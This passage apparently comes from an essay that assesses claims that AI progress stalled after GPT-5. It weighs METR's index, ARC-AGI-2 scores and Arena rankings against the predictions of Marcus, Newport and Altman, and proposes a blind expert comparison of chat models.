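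Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Naam attributes much of the rise to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

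Marcus was therefore wrong if he meant that GPT-5 marked the start of a general plateau. His comparison with Grok 4 could hardly have shown a plateau, because Grok 4 was only a month older. In Ho and colleagues' scores, GPT-5 is 0.14 units ahead of Grok 4, or about three months of progress at the average rate. Marcus's argument that models fail on unfamiliar problems is harder to test. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores counts against it, but developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

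Newport's account is partly right. He thought progress had slowed when companies turned from larger pretraining runs to post-training, but the index rose faster in that period. Every model that set a new record on it between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, and developers make such models largely through post-training. Newport also said that the gains had become narrower and less useful. The index can't show whether he was right about that, because it consists mostly of the kind of checkable tasks that post-training improves most. The small rise in software releases and METR's results on judgment support this second claim. OpenAI's figures count against it, at least for technical work, since success on real research tasks roughly doubled in seven months.

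Altman's claim was only about chat, where the evidence varies by type of request. Simple factual requests are close to solved. On harder ones, voters often can't check the answers, so an even vote is weak evidence of a stall. Requests for difficult advice are far from solved, since even the best model in EuroExec fell well short of the experts. However, that study compared models from 2026 with each other and not with GPT-5.

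GPT-5 has fallen to 113th place on Arena, so voters there have registered some improvement. Progress has therefore not completely stalled, but Altman had predicted only that chat would not get much better, and a rank doesn't measure how much it has improved.

A fairer test of his prediction would compare a frozen copy of the August 2025 GPT-5 with a current model. Both would hold the same multi-turn conversations about problems such as a contract dispute or a child's fever, and specialists would judge them blind. About a thousand decisive judgments would usually be enough to detect a win rate of 55%. If the specialists split evenly but could write clearly better replies themselves, progress in chat would have stalled. If they clearly preferred the current model while ordinary users did not, the limit would have been ordinary users' ability to judge the replies.
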